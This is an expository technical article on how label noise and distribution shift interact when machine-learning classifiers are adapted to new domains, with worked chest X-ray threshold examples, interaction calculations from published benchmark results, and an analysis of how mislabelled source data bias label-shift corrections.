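# Label noise and distribution shift in model adaptation: how they compound and why they are hard to tell apart

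## What label noise, distribution shift and adaptation are

Label noise means that some training examples have wrong labels. Distribution shift means that the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. Model adaptation means changing a trained model to make it work on the new data, usually with few or no correct labels for that data. Label noise and distribution shift often occur together. *Transfer Learning with Label Noise* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that methods for moving a model to new data generally assume the original labels are correct, though in practice they often are not.

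A classifier assigns an input, such as a chest X-ray, to one class from a fixed list ("healthy" or "pneumonia", for example). Its developers collect examples, each an input with a label, and run a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the loss, a measure of its errors. The program has no source for the correct classes other than these labels. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded label. The loss on an example is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. With enough examples, the model learns to estimate how likely each label is for a given input, written $P(Y \mid X)$, under the conditions in which people gathered and labelled the data.

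The main reason to move a model to new data is that good labels are expensive. Labelling clinical data takes a lot of work, so a hospital with very few labelled records has good reason to use a model trained at a hospital with many. Yu and colleagues observe that medical records differ between hospitals and between age groups. The data the model first trained on are called the source domain, and the data it is moved to are called the target domain.

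The accuracy a model loses when it is moved to new data varies widely. *NeuroPlast*, a study of neural networks for medical images, includes a chest X-ray model trained on images of children in Guangzhou. It scored 97.9% on images from the same collection and 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh, where it still caught 99.4% of the pneumonia cases but cleared only 59.4% of the healthy patients. When a skin-cancer model in the same study was moved from Vienna images to Barcelona images, the share of melanomas it caught fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* describes a model that was moved between two hospitals and performed almost as well in one direction but noticeably worse in the other. Figures like these don't show what caused the loss, because patients, machines and labelling habits may all differ at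 once.

### Label noise

Every example has, at least in principle, a clean label $Y$, which is correct, and a recorded label $\tilde{Y}$, which the training program uses. Label noise is any mismatch between them, and the noise rate is the probability of a mismatch. The transition matrix $T$ is the standard way to describe how clean labels turn into recorded ones. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of class $i$ receives the recorded label $j$. Each row sums to one, and the diagonal entries are the probabilities that examples of each class are labeled correctly.

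The simplest form of label noise is symmetric noise, which spreads errors evenly across the wrong classes. With $K$ classes and a noise rate of $\varepsilon$, a label stays correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and changes to each particular wrong class with probability $\varepsilon/(K-1)$. For ten classes and 40% noise, that is about 4.4% per wrong class. A careless annotator who clicks at random would produce something like this, but symmetric noise is mostly used in experiments, where researchers take a clean dataset and randomly change some of its labels. Some researchers draw the new label from all the classes, including the correct one, so a nominal 40% noise rate in a ten-class problem makes only 36% of the labels wrong. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) compares the two conventions. Comparing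 noise rates across papers requires knowing which convention each one uses.

Real mistakes usually have a direction. In class-conditional noise the chance of an error depends on the clean class, and on nothing else about the example. Suppose that the annotators at a hospital overlook pneumonia more often than they imagine it:

| Clean label | Recorded as "healthy" | Recorded as "pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|
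| Healthy | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Suppose 800 of 1,000 X-rays come from healthy patients and 200 from patients with pneumonia. On average, annotators label 80 of the healthy patients as sick and 60 of the sick patients as healthy, for an overall noise rate of 14%. Of the 220 images labeled "pneumonia", 80 are wrong, more than a third, compared with only 60 of the 780 labeled "healthy". Annotators mislabel healthy patients less often than sick ones (10% versus 30%), but they make more errors on healthy patients because there are four times as many.

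Class-conditional noise assumes that every pneumonia image is equally likely to be mislabeled, which is unrealistic because readers misread faint shadows more often than obvious ones. When the chance of an error depends on the input itself, the noise is instance-dependent, and a separate matrix $T(x)$ for each input $x$ replaces the single matrix $T$. If some inputs are so misleading that their recorded labels are almost surely wrong, the noise is called unbounded.

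*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) tested which of these descriptions fits human error. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with three workers labelling each image. A single worker's label was wrong about 17% to 18% of the time, and a majority vote of the three reduced the error rate to 9%. A worst-case set, which uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, has a noise rate of 40%. Some confusions were much more common than others (trucks and automobiles were swapped in 25% to 30% of cases), which a class-conditional matrix can express. The researchers then sorted the images of each true class into five clusters by appearance and compared the errors across clusters. Under class-conditional noise, all the clusters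 of deer, for example, should show the same pattern of mistakes. The patterns differed, and a statistical test rejected the assumption of class-conditional noise with a p-value of $1.8 \times 10^{-36}$. That p-value probably overstates the test's precision, because the test reuses the same images and labels ten times with slight alterations, but the raw error patterns also differ between clusters.

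Whether label errors are human or artificial also matters for training. A standard network trained on the pessimistic set reached 77.7% accuracy on clean test images, nine points lower than one trained with artificial noise from the same average transition matrix. On the hundred-class sister dataset, where the workers got 40% of the labels wrong, the gap was only about one point, so the extra harm from human error varies between datasets.

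Wrong labels can come from annotators, from disagreement between experts, or from images that don't contain enough information to determine the label. Yu and colleagues also list digitisation errors as a source in medical data. Sometimes no single label is right. For example, Wei and colleagues found photographs of a man holding a flatfish where the official label was "flatfish", but workers had reasonably chosen "man".

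Large datasets often come from the web, where a picture takes its label from the search term or the text around it. Wei and colleagues cite noise rates, estimated from a subset with verified labels, of 38% for Clothing1M, which has a million clothing photographs, and 20% for Food-101N, which has 310,000 food photographs. A sensor, another model or a simple program can also assign labels automatically. A program that searches radiologists' reports for the word "pneumonia" will make a mistake whenever the phrase "no sign of pneumonia" appears, so its errors are far from random.

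### Distribution shift

*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) defines a domain as a joint distribution $P(X, Y)$ of inputs and labels. Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distributions of the source and target domains. A joint distribution can be factored as $P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$ or as $P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$, and the named kinds of shift depend on which factor changes and which stays fixed.

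Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the distribution of labels given an input stays the same. For example, a model might be trained on chest X-rays from a hospital with mostly middle-aged patients and then used at one where most patients are over eighty. The probability of each diagnosis given a particular image is unchanged, but the model can still be less accurate at the new hospital because it was trained on few images of old lungs and its estimates for them are poor.

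Under label shift, the classes change in frequency, while the inputs within each class keep their distribution. During influenza season, for example, more patients have pneumonia, but pneumonia looks the same as before. If an image is twice as common among pneumonia patients as among healthy ones, Bayes' rule gives a patient with that image an 18% chance of pneumonia when 10% of all patients have it, and a 46% chance when 30% do. The correct prediction for the same image therefore changes with the class frequencies, and a model that keeps its old estimate will miss cases. Yu and colleagues, who call this target shift, distinguish it from covariate shift by the direction of causation. Label shift is the natural assumption when the label causes the input, as a disease causes the shadow on an X-ray, while covariate shift suits problems in which the input causes the label.

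Concept shift is a change in the distribution of the label given the input. The influenza example technically fits this definition, but people mostly use the term for cases in which the rule connecting inputs to labels has changed. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change*, name new annotating criteria as one cause. Suppose one hospital records a lung nodule as suspicious from six millimetres upwards and another from eight. A seven-millimetre nodule then gets opposite labels, and even a model that learned the first hospital's rule perfectly will be wrong about it at the second. Wrong labels in the source data can look exactly the same, because they also change the label that goes with a given input.

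In the fourth kind, generalised target shift, class frequencies and the inputs within each class both change, independently of each other. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of hospitals whose equipment stains tissue slides differently. If a model trained at one hospital is used at another that is also a cancer centre, it will see more malignant slides, and both malignant and benign slides will look unfamiliar.

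Combinations of distribution shifts are probably the norm in medicine. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, lists patient demographics, disease prevalence, scanner hardware and imaging protocols among the factors that differ between sites. Differences in demographics suggest covariate shift and differences in prevalence suggest label shift, while different scanners and protocols alter the images within every class. Moving a model to a new site could bring all four differences at once. The review found models that lost up to 24% of their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly clear, at new sites. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients they catch, stayed above 85% in most of the tests.

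Distribution shift can also develop gradually while a model stays in the same setting. Li, Hsu and their colleagues treat this drift over time as another form of the same problem, in which data arrive as a stream instead of in two separate batches.

### Ways of adapting a model

Adaptation settings differ mainly in what the practitioner has available. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the practitioner has labelled source data and unlabelled target data. A common approach trains the network so that its internal representations of inputs from the two domains are hard to tell apart, in the hope that a decision rule learned from the source labels will work for both.

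Hospitals can seldom share patient records, so adaptation methods that need the source data are hard to use in the very cases that motivate them. Source-free adaptation uses only the trained model and unlabelled target examples. Liang and colleagues present it as the safer choice for medical data on privacy grounds. However, nobody at the target site can inspect or correct the source labels, so anything the model learned from wrong labels is carried over. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a stricter version in which there is no source-trained model either, and adaptation starts from a general-purpose model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

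In test-time adaptation, a deployed model adjusts to unlabelled target data just before making its predictions. In one variant, the model adapts to each small batch of inputs separately and then discards the adjustment. In the online variant, batches arrive in sequence, the model uses each only once, and what it learns from early batches carries over to later ones. Liang and colleagues count source-free adaptation as a kind of test-time adaptation, whereas Xiao (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, reserves the term for models that train only on source data and adapt during inference.

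Fine-tuning needs at least some target labels. For example, a radiologist at the new hospital labels a hundred scans, and further training on them updates some or all of the model's parameters. With so few examples, each labeling mistake has a considerable effect on the training.

In domain generalisation, which is not adaptation in the strict sense, developers train a model on several source domains, such as five hospitals, and hope that what works in all five will work in a sixth from which they have no data.

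When target labels are missing, many methods train the model on its own predictions for the target data, called pseudo-labels. Some pseudo-labels will be wrong, so adaptation can introduce label noise even when every source label is correct.

### Memorisation and early learning

The effect of wrong labels on a neural network depends on how long it trains. With enough training, a network can fit them completely. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed this by replacing every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. A standard network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would give with ten classes. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Random labels contain no general pattern, so the network must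 have fitted them one by one, which researchers call memorisation.

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) concludes that networks able to memorise all their training data learn simple patterns shared by many examples before memorising anything. The researchers trained a network from 100 random starting points for one epoch, which is one pass through the data. With real data, the network got many examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. With random data, the examples differed much less in how often the network got them right.

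This order is useful when labels are noisy, as Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) showed in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels scrambled. Early in training, it predicted the correct class even for many of the mislabelled images. Later, it reproduced the wrong labels instead. They called these phases early learning and memorisation, and proved that both occur even in a simple linear classifier with two classes.

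The proof depends on how much each example contributes to a training step. A step moves the parameters in a direction that is a sum over examples, each weighted by the gap between the model's predicted probability for a class and the recorded label (one or zero). At the start the predictions are uninformative and the gaps are all about the same size, so the correctly labelled majority determines the direction. As the model gets those examples right, their gaps shrink towards zero. The gaps for mislabelled examples widen as the model grows more confident of the true class, until these examples account for most of the step. If the inputs have enough dimensions for the number of examples, the model can then fit every wrong label separately. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) adds that the contributions of mislabelled examples point in conflicting directions early in training and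 partly cancel, while those of correctly labelled examples in the same class align.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves the two stages for a two-layer convolutional network, which is closer to real networks than the models in earlier theory. At the end of the first stage, the network predicts the true class of every training example, including the mislabelled ones. By the time the loss has converged, the network has fitted a fixed share of the wrong labels, and its test error is at least half the smaller of the two flip rates. This bound is somewhat limited because the theorem assumes that test inputs contain noise patches from the training images, and the network has memorised those patches.

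More recently, Baygorrea and Gomes studied memorisation in greater detail by training simple networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They measured how much information the predictions carry about the recorded labels beyond what the correct digit provides. This quantity rose on the training images as the networks memorised more of the wrong labels. It stayed near zero on new images with noisy labels drawn afresh by the same rule, as expected, because random errors contain no pattern that could carry over.

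In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on 40,000 four-digit addition sums, 5% of them with wrong answers, and found that the models learned to add before they memorised the errors. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct first digit for nearly all the corrupted sums. After step 5,000, they began to give the memorised wrong answers, but a probe halfway through the network could still recover the correct digit in about half of the cases, and the memorised one in only about a tenth.

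Two practical rules rely on this order. One is to stop training early, before the model memorises wrong labels. The other is the small-loss rule, which treats examples with low loss early in training as correctly labelled. *ChronoSelect* (2025) still describes this rule as a cornerstone of a vast number of methods for noisy labels.

Networks do not always fit correct labels before wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, and the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly earlier than the correct ones. This held for every optimiser they tried, and a three-layer network on MNIST behaved the same way. They connect the reversal with full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole dataset and a wrongly labelled example can have a stronger effect on training than a correctly labelled one. Most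 practical training uses small random batches, so the finding may not carry over to many deployed models, but it means that the small-loss rule depends on how the network is trained. Du and colleagues mention another exception, grokking, in which a network memorises its training set first and learns the general rule only long afterwards.

Human errors also weaken the rule. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorise people's wrong labels more easily than artificial ones at the same noise rate. They attribute this to people making most of their mistakes on ambiguous images, where the wrong label is also plausible.

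## When the two causes add up, amplify each other or cancel

Settling whether label noise and distribution shift compound takes four error rates. A researcher trains one model on clean source labels and another on noisy ones, then tests both in the source domain and in the target domain, always scoring against clean labels. Write $E_0$ for the error with neither cause, $E_N$ with noise alone, $E_S$ with shift alone and $E_{NS}$ with both. Noise alone costs $E_N - E_0$ and shift alone costs $E_S - E_0$. The interaction is the part of the joint loss that these two leave over:

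$$I = (E_{NS}-E_0) - (E_N-E_0) - (E_S-E_0) = E_{NS} - E_N - E_S + E_0$$

If $I$ is zero, the losses add up. If it is positive, each cause makes the other more harmful. If it is negative, the losses overlap and the total is smaller than their sum. The causes cancel only if $E_{NS}$ is also below the larger of $E_N$ and $E_S$, meaning that adding one cause improves a model already damaged by the other. The interaction belongs to neither cause alone, so dividing it between them requires another rule.

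### A two-class example

Suppose software reduces each chest X-ray to a single score. Scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in each group, with a mean of −1 for healthy patients and +1 for pneumonia patients, and the two groups are equally common. A classifier predicts pneumonia when the score is above some threshold. The most accurate threshold is 0, because the two bell curves cross there, and it misclassifies 15.9% of each group.

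Now let the annotators record 40% of the pneumonia cases as healthy and make no mistakes in the other direction. For every healthy patient with score $x$ there are $e^{2x}$ pneumonia patients with that score. Of those, $0.6e^{2x}$ carry the label "pneumonia", and the other $0.4e^{2x}$ join the healthy patient under the label "healthy". With plenty of data, training puts the threshold where the two labels are equally common:

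$$0.6\,e^{2x} = 1 + 0.4\,e^{2x} \;\Rightarrow\; e^{2x} = 5 \;\Rightarrow\; x = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 5 \approx 0.805$$

This higher threshold misses 42.3% of the pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 3.6% of the healthy patients, an average error of 22.9%.

The shift comes from a second hospital, whose scanner lowers every score by 1. Scores there centre on 0 for pneumonia patients and −2 for healthy ones. The clean threshold of 0 now misses half the pneumonia cases, giving an error of 26.1%. The noisy threshold of 0.805 misses 79% of the pneumonia cases, giving an error of 39.6%. A third hospital has a scanner that raises every score by 1.

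| Source labels | Source domain | Scores lowered by 1 | Scores raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.9% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| 40% of pneumonia recorded as healthy | 22.9% | 39.6% | 16.3% |

Noise alone lowers performance by 7.0 points at the second hospital and shift alone by 10.3, for a sum of 17.3. Together they lower it by 23.7 points, so the interaction is 6.4 points. All differences were calculated before rounding.

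This happens because the error depends only on how far the threshold is from the best one for the data at hand. At the second hospital the best threshold is −1, so the clean threshold is 1 too high and the noisy one is 1.805 too high. Error rises slowly near the best threshold and faster further out, so the same displacement of 0.805 adds 7 points when it starts from the best threshold and about 13.5 when the shift has already left the threshold 1 too high.

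At the third hospital the best threshold is +1, and the noisy threshold of 0.805 is close to it. Noise and shift nearly cancel, leaving an error of 16.3% and an interaction of about −17 points. Cleaning the source labels before deploying the model there would raise its error from 16.3% to 26.1%.

Both shifts are equally large and do equal harm when the labels are clean. With biased labels, the outcome depends on whether the annotators' bias pushes the threshold in the same direction as the scanner does. If the two hospitals are unrelated, there is no reason to expect the bias and the scanner's effect to align or to oppose each other.

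Even when label noise and distribution shift act in the same direction, their interaction can be negative. If the scanner lowers scores by 2 instead of 1, the clean threshold misclassifies 42.1% of patients and the noisy one 48.2%, and the interaction is about −1 point. A classifier that calls everybody healthy is wrong about only half the patients, so when the shift alone brings the error close to 50%, noise can add little.

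### Noise with no direction

Symmetric noise behaves quite differently in this example. Let annotators flip a share $\rho$ of labels in both classes, and write $\eta(x)$ for the true probability of pneumonia at score $x$. The probability that the recorded label is "pneumonia" is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\rho)\left(\eta(x)-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

For any $\rho$ below one half, this exceeds one half exactly when $\eta(x)$ does. The threshold therefore stays at 0, the lower row of the table becomes identical to the upper one, and the interaction is zero for every shift. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) proves general conditions of this kind, stated in terms of a weighted difference between the two classes' mislabelling probabilities. The noise can vary from one input to the next, provided it doesn't depend on the true class.

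All of this assumes enough data for random mistakes to average out. They don't average out in a model that memorises its training labels, as *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows with simulated data. Each input had 300 numbers, only one of which was related to the class, and by default a fifth of the 300 training labels were wrong. The relevant number doesn't predict the wrong labels, so a linear classifier can fit them only by giving weight to the irrelevant numbers. Shifting the irrelevant numbers in the target data barely affected the accuracy of a classifier trained on clean labels, but one trained on noisy labels lost accuracy sharply as the shift was turned to push against its weights. Nearly all of the noisy model's loss from the shift therefore comes from the interaction between the two causes.

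The direction of the shift matters here too. When the shift lay within 45° of the most harmful direction, classifiers that did better in the source domain did worse in the target domain. As the angle approached 90°, the usual pattern returned, and classifiers that did better in the source domain also did better in the target domain. Over the range of dataset sizes tested, more data raised source accuracy at every noise rate but lowered target accuracy when the labels were noisy.

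*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) is a theoretical study of models that predict a number instead of a class. It compares an easy and a hard covariate shift as the random error in the training labels increases. With little label noise, the hard shift gives the larger error, but past a certain noise level the easy shift does. This happens because the variance, the part of the error that comes from fitting accidents of the particular training sample, grows faster under the easy shift and eventually outweighs the difference in difficulty. If that carries over to classifiers, a ranking of target domains made with clean labels may not hold with noisy ones.

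### What measured grids show

In real datasets nobody knows the direction of the bias in advance, so researchers have to measure all four cells. Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025) did so in *Noise-Aware Generalization* while developing a filter for wrong labels. They trained image classifiers on all but one of a dataset's domains, then tested them on new images from the training domains (in-domain) and on the remaining domain (out-of-domain), leaving out each domain in turn. One dataset, Office-Home, contains pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, such as clip art and photographs. Another, TerraIncognita, contains wildlife camera pictures. To add noise, they picked pairs of easily confused classes by hand and flipped 20% or 40% of the labels between them.

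They compared plain training, which just minimises the average loss, with two domain generalisation methods, SAGM and ERM++. The table below shows the accuracies they reported, in per cent, without noise and with 40% noise. The last two columns are calculated from those accuracies.

| Dataset and method | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Interaction (points of error) | Accuracy kept under noise, in / out |
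|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, SAGM | 83.4 → 62.0 | 69.1 → 52.0 | −4.3 | 74% / 75% |
| Office-Home, ERM++ | 85.1 → 63.1 | 71.7 → 52.3 | −2.6 | 74% / 73% |
| Office-Home, plain | 80.6 → 57.8 | 65.6 → 46.6 | −3.8 | 72% / 71% |
| TerraIncognita, SAGM | 86.7 → 56.4 | 51.3 → 30.9 | −9.9 | 65% / 60% |
| TerraIncognita, ERM++ | 85.9 → 56.1 | 47.5 → 30.6 | −12.9 | 65% / 64% |
| TerraIncognita, plain | 84.1 → 53.0 | 46.3 → 33.8 | −18.6 | 63% / 73% |

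Measured in percentage points, the interaction is negative in every row. With SAGM on TerraIncognita, noise alone lowers accuracy by 30.3 points and shift alone by 35.4, but the two together lower it by 55.8, less than their sum of 65.7. This is closer to the ceiling in the X-ray example, because the model starts from 51.3% out of domain and noise has fewer correct predictions to spoil. It isn't cancellation, since the model does far worse with both causes than with either alone.

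Comparing ratios of accuracy gives a different answer from comparing differences. If noise and shift spoiled predictions independently, noise would remove the same fraction of a model's accuracy in both domains. This nearly happens on Office-Home, where SAGM keeps 74% of its accuracy in-domain and 75% out-of-domain. On TerraIncognita, SAGM keeps 65% in-domain but only 60% out-of-domain. Independence would predict 33.4% accuracy there with both causes present, but the measured accuracy is 30.9%. The same four TerraIncognita accuracies therefore show overlap when compared by differences and amplification when compared by ratios. Ratios of error rates indicate overlap again, since noise multiplies SAGM's error by 3.3 in-domain (13.3% to 43.6%) but by only 1.4 out-of-domain (48.7% to 69.1%).

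The right scale depends on the purpose. Counting misdiagnosed patients requires percentage points, while the ratio of accuracies is more useful for asking whether the two causes act through separate mechanisms. A claim that noise and shift "compound" is hard to interpret without knowing which scale was used.

The interaction also depends on the training method. On TerraIncognita, plain training kept a larger share of its accuracy out-of-domain than in-domain, while SAGM did the reverse. With 20% noise, SAGM lost 8.5 points in-domain and 10.9 out-of-domain, an interaction of +2.4 points, while ERM++ lost 10.0 and 2.5 on the same images, an interaction of −7.5. The +2.4 is the only positive value among the eleven interactions one can compute from the published figures. Wang and colleagues chose their confusable pairs without reference to the domains, so there was no particular reason for the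 noise to push the models in the same direction as the shift.

Their symmetric noise also did a lot of damage, despite having no direction. With 60% symmetric noise on Office-Home, the three baselines reached only 46% to 57% accuracy in-domain and 40% to 49% out-of-domain. The correct class kept 40% of a class's labels and each wrong class received about 1%, so the best possible classifier hadn't changed. The drop in accuracy must come from limited data and memorisation. The gap between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy shrank from 13–15 points with clean labels to 5–8 points.

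Older experiments provide less information about the interaction. In 2021 Wiles and colleagues added uniform label noise at increasing rates to training sets in which some kinds of image were rare, with as few as ten examples (blue shapes, for instance, in a dataset of coloured shapes). The test sets contained all kinds equally. They compared 19 methods and found that the ranking stayed reasonably consistent under noise. Their results are useful for choosing a method, but the interaction can't be calculated from them because the researchers held the amount of shift fixed while they varied the noise, and reported each result as a percentage change against a baseline network.

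In *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained image models with guidance from text descriptions of each class. In their main results, when symmetric noise rose from 10% to 25%, all six methods they compared lost accuracy on the unseen domain in all five datasets, by between 0.8 and 9.8 points. They also report that more noise improved accuracy in some settings, which they attribute to noise discouraging the model from fitting irrelevant detail.

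### Fine-tuning on another model's labels

Developers increasingly fine-tune language models on labels written by another model, which makes more mistakes on data unlike its own training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) varied both the labels and the shift. They trained a small model on correct labels to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews, then used it to label more reviews for training a larger model. These reviews came either from the same reviewers as the small model's training data or from different ones. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on the correct labels for these reviews.

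When a Llama model with 1 billion parameters labelled familiar reviewers' texts for one with 8 billion, the larger model reached 70.2%, against 71.3% with correct labels. With unfamiliar reviewers it reached 68.6%, against 72.2%. The loss from wrong labels therefore rose from 1.1 points to about 3.6. In a pair of Qwen models, it rose from 0.8 points to 3.1. The interaction, meaning the extra loss with unfamiliar reviewers, is between 2 and 2.5 points for both pairs. The loss more than tripled even though the small models' own error rates were only about 1.5 points higher on unfamiliar reviewers. Perhaps a labeller outside its domain makes more consistent mistakes, which are easier for another model to copy.

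A simpler explanation for part of it is that the runs with unfamiliar reviewers used more fine-tuning data, which probably helps a model with correct labels more than one with wrong labels. With correct labels, the larger models did score higher on the unfamiliar reviewers than on the familiar ones. Also, the shift is between the labeller's training data and the reviews it labels, while the larger model is tested on reviews from the same source as its fine-tuning data. The experiment therefore measures how shift makes labels worse, not how shift affects a model fine-tuned on noisy labels.

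In a second experiment, the small model judged which of two answers was better, and the larger model learned from these preferences. One small model was trained on judgments of harmlessness and another on judgments of helpfulness, and both then supplied preferences about harmlessness. In comparisons scored by GPT-4o, the larger model won 61.5% of the time with preferences from the first, 61.4% with preferences from the second, and 67.0% with correct preferences, so the interaction was close to zero. However, the small model trained on helpfulness supplied three times as many examples, which may have hidden a drop in performance.

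The problem was clearest with images. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, a strong vision model trained on labels from AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, closed about 61% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the accuracy that training on correct labels would have given. Jeon and colleagues then had AlexNet label versions of such photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the strong model trained on those labels was less accurate than AlexNet.

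## How wrong source labels spoil the correction for shift

Most adaptation methods estimate how the target domain differs from the source domain and then correct for the difference. If the estimate relies on source labels, wrong labels distort the correction as well as the model. *Label-Noise Robust Domain Adaptation* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), first posted as *Transfer Learning with Label Noise*, shows which kinds of shift this affects, assuming class-conditional noise.

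### Which corrections need labels

Under covariate shift, the standard correction weights each source example by the frequency of its input in the target domain divided by its frequency in the source domain. If patients over eighty supply 10% of the source X-rays and 40% of the target ones, each of their source X-rays gets a weight of 4, and everyone else's gets 0.67. Computing these weights takes no labels, so wrong labels can't affect them. Wrong labels do affect the classifier trained on the weighted examples, and Yu and colleagues recommend adding an ordinary noise-correcting method when training it.

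If the rate of labeling errors varies with the input, the weights can also raise the noise rate. Suppose patients over eighty make up 10% of the source data, and annotators mislabel 30% of their X-rays and 5% of the rest. The noise rate is 7.5% in the source data, but if weighting raises the older patients' share to 40%, it becomes 15%. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), which supplements noisy labels with a small clean dataset, proves that its guarantees still hold under covariate shift. The proof assumes that the probability of each label and of each annotation error, given the input, stays the same across the shift.

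Model shift is a combination of covariate and concept shift in which the inputs and the rule linking them to labels change independently. Correcting for the change in the rule requires comparing labels between the domains, so wrong source labels can seriously distort the correction. Methods for model shift assume a continuous label, a few clean target labels and a rule that changes smoothly from one input to the next. This smoothness helps random label errors average out.

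A constant error in the source labels may do no harm. Suppose the source hospital records every nodule 2 mm too large, and the target hospital's measuring method gives readings 5 mm above the correct source value. Comparing the two sets of labels gives an estimated shift of 3 mm instead of 5 mm. But the source model also predicts 2 mm too much, so adding 3 mm to its predictions gives the right answer at the target hospital.

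### Estimating class frequencies from mislabelled data

Label shift is harder to correct because the correction requires the class frequencies in the target domain, which has no labels. The usual approach is to estimate them by finding the mixture of source classes that best reproduces the target inputs.

Suppose half the source X-rays show pneumonia (class 1) and half are healthy (class 2), and annotators record 20% of the pneumonia cases as healthy but make no other errors. At the target hospital, 70% of the X-rays show pneumonia. Write $f_1$ and $f_2$ for the distributions of X-rays within the two true classes. Label shift leaves these unchanged, so the target X-rays follow $0.7f_1 + 0.3f_2$. With clean labels, the estimator would recover the target proportions of 70% and 30%.

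With the recorded labels, 40 of every 100 source X-rays carry the label "pneumonia", all of them correctly. The other 60 carry the label "healthy", but 10 of them show pneumonia. The recorded pneumonia class therefore still follows $f_1$, while the recorded healthy class follows $\tfrac{1}{6}f_1 + \tfrac{5}{6}f_2$. The estimator looks for shares $a$ and $b$ of these two recorded classes that reproduce the target. Matching the amounts of $f_1$ and $f_2$ gives two equations:

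$$a + \tfrac{1}{6}b = 0.7, \qquad \tfrac{5}{6}b = 0.3$$

The solution is $b = 0.36$ and $a = 0.64$, so the estimate is 64/36 instead of the true 70/30. More data wouldn't help, because the equations already assume unlimited X-rays. The estimate also differs from the 56/44 that the same annotators would record at the target hospital, where they would again miss a fifth of the pneumonia cases.

An error of six percentage points in the estimated class frequencies can be enough to change a diagnosis. If an X-ray is twice as common among healthy patients as among pneumonia patients, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that the patient is healthy with the true frequencies and a 53% chance with the estimated ones.

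Yu and colleagues prove that with two classes the estimate is right only if $\pi_{12}\,q_1 = \pi_{21}\,q_2$. Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the true target frequencies, $\pi_{12}$ is the fraction of recorded class 1 that really belongs to class 2, and $\pi_{21}$ is the reverse. In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.05. They note that the condition holds when the target domain is balanced and the noise is symmetric. The source domain must be balanced too, because symmetric noise contaminates the rarer class more heavily.

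Symmetric noise can push the estimate the other way. Yu and colleagues generated two-class data with a balanced source domain, flipped 40% of the labels and varied the share of class 1 in the target domain from 10% to 90%. An earlier method, conditional invariant components (CIC), estimated the class ratio well only when the target was balanced or nearly all one class. This is because recorded class 1 contains 60% true class 1 and recorded class 2 contains 40%, so no mixture of the two can contain more than 60% true class 1. Matching a target with 70% class 1 would take 150% of recorded class 1 and −50% of recorded class 2, so an estimator that allows only shares between 0 and 100% returns 100% class 1.

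Black-box shift estimation, another standard method, needs only a trained classifier. It uses source examples to measure how often the classifier predicts each class for examples of each class (the confusion matrix), then solves for the class frequencies that would explain the classifier's predictions on the target data. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) explains that the confusion matrix comes from held-out source examples with known labels. Wrong labels among those examples distort the matrix. Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of each class. It will predict pneumonia for 66% of the target X-rays. A sixth of the held-out X-rays recorded as healthy show pneumonia, so the classifier appears to predict pneumonia for 23.3% of healthy patients when the true rate is 10%. Solving $0.9a + 0.233(1-a) = 0.66$ for the pneumonia share $a$ gives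 64% again.

Recent work on robust estimators mostly deals with faults other than wrong source labels. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) studies target samples that contain outliers. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) allows a fraction of the source domains to be corrupted in any way. This would cover one hospital with careless annotators among many with good ones, but not a labeling mistake that every hospital makes.

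### Aligning features

Alignment methods make a network's features, its internal representations of inputs, similar across the source and target domains. Some transform the features so that their averages reflect the whole shape of each distribution, then shrink the distance between the source and target averages. Others train a second network to use the features to tell the domains apart, while the first learns to produce features that make this difficult.

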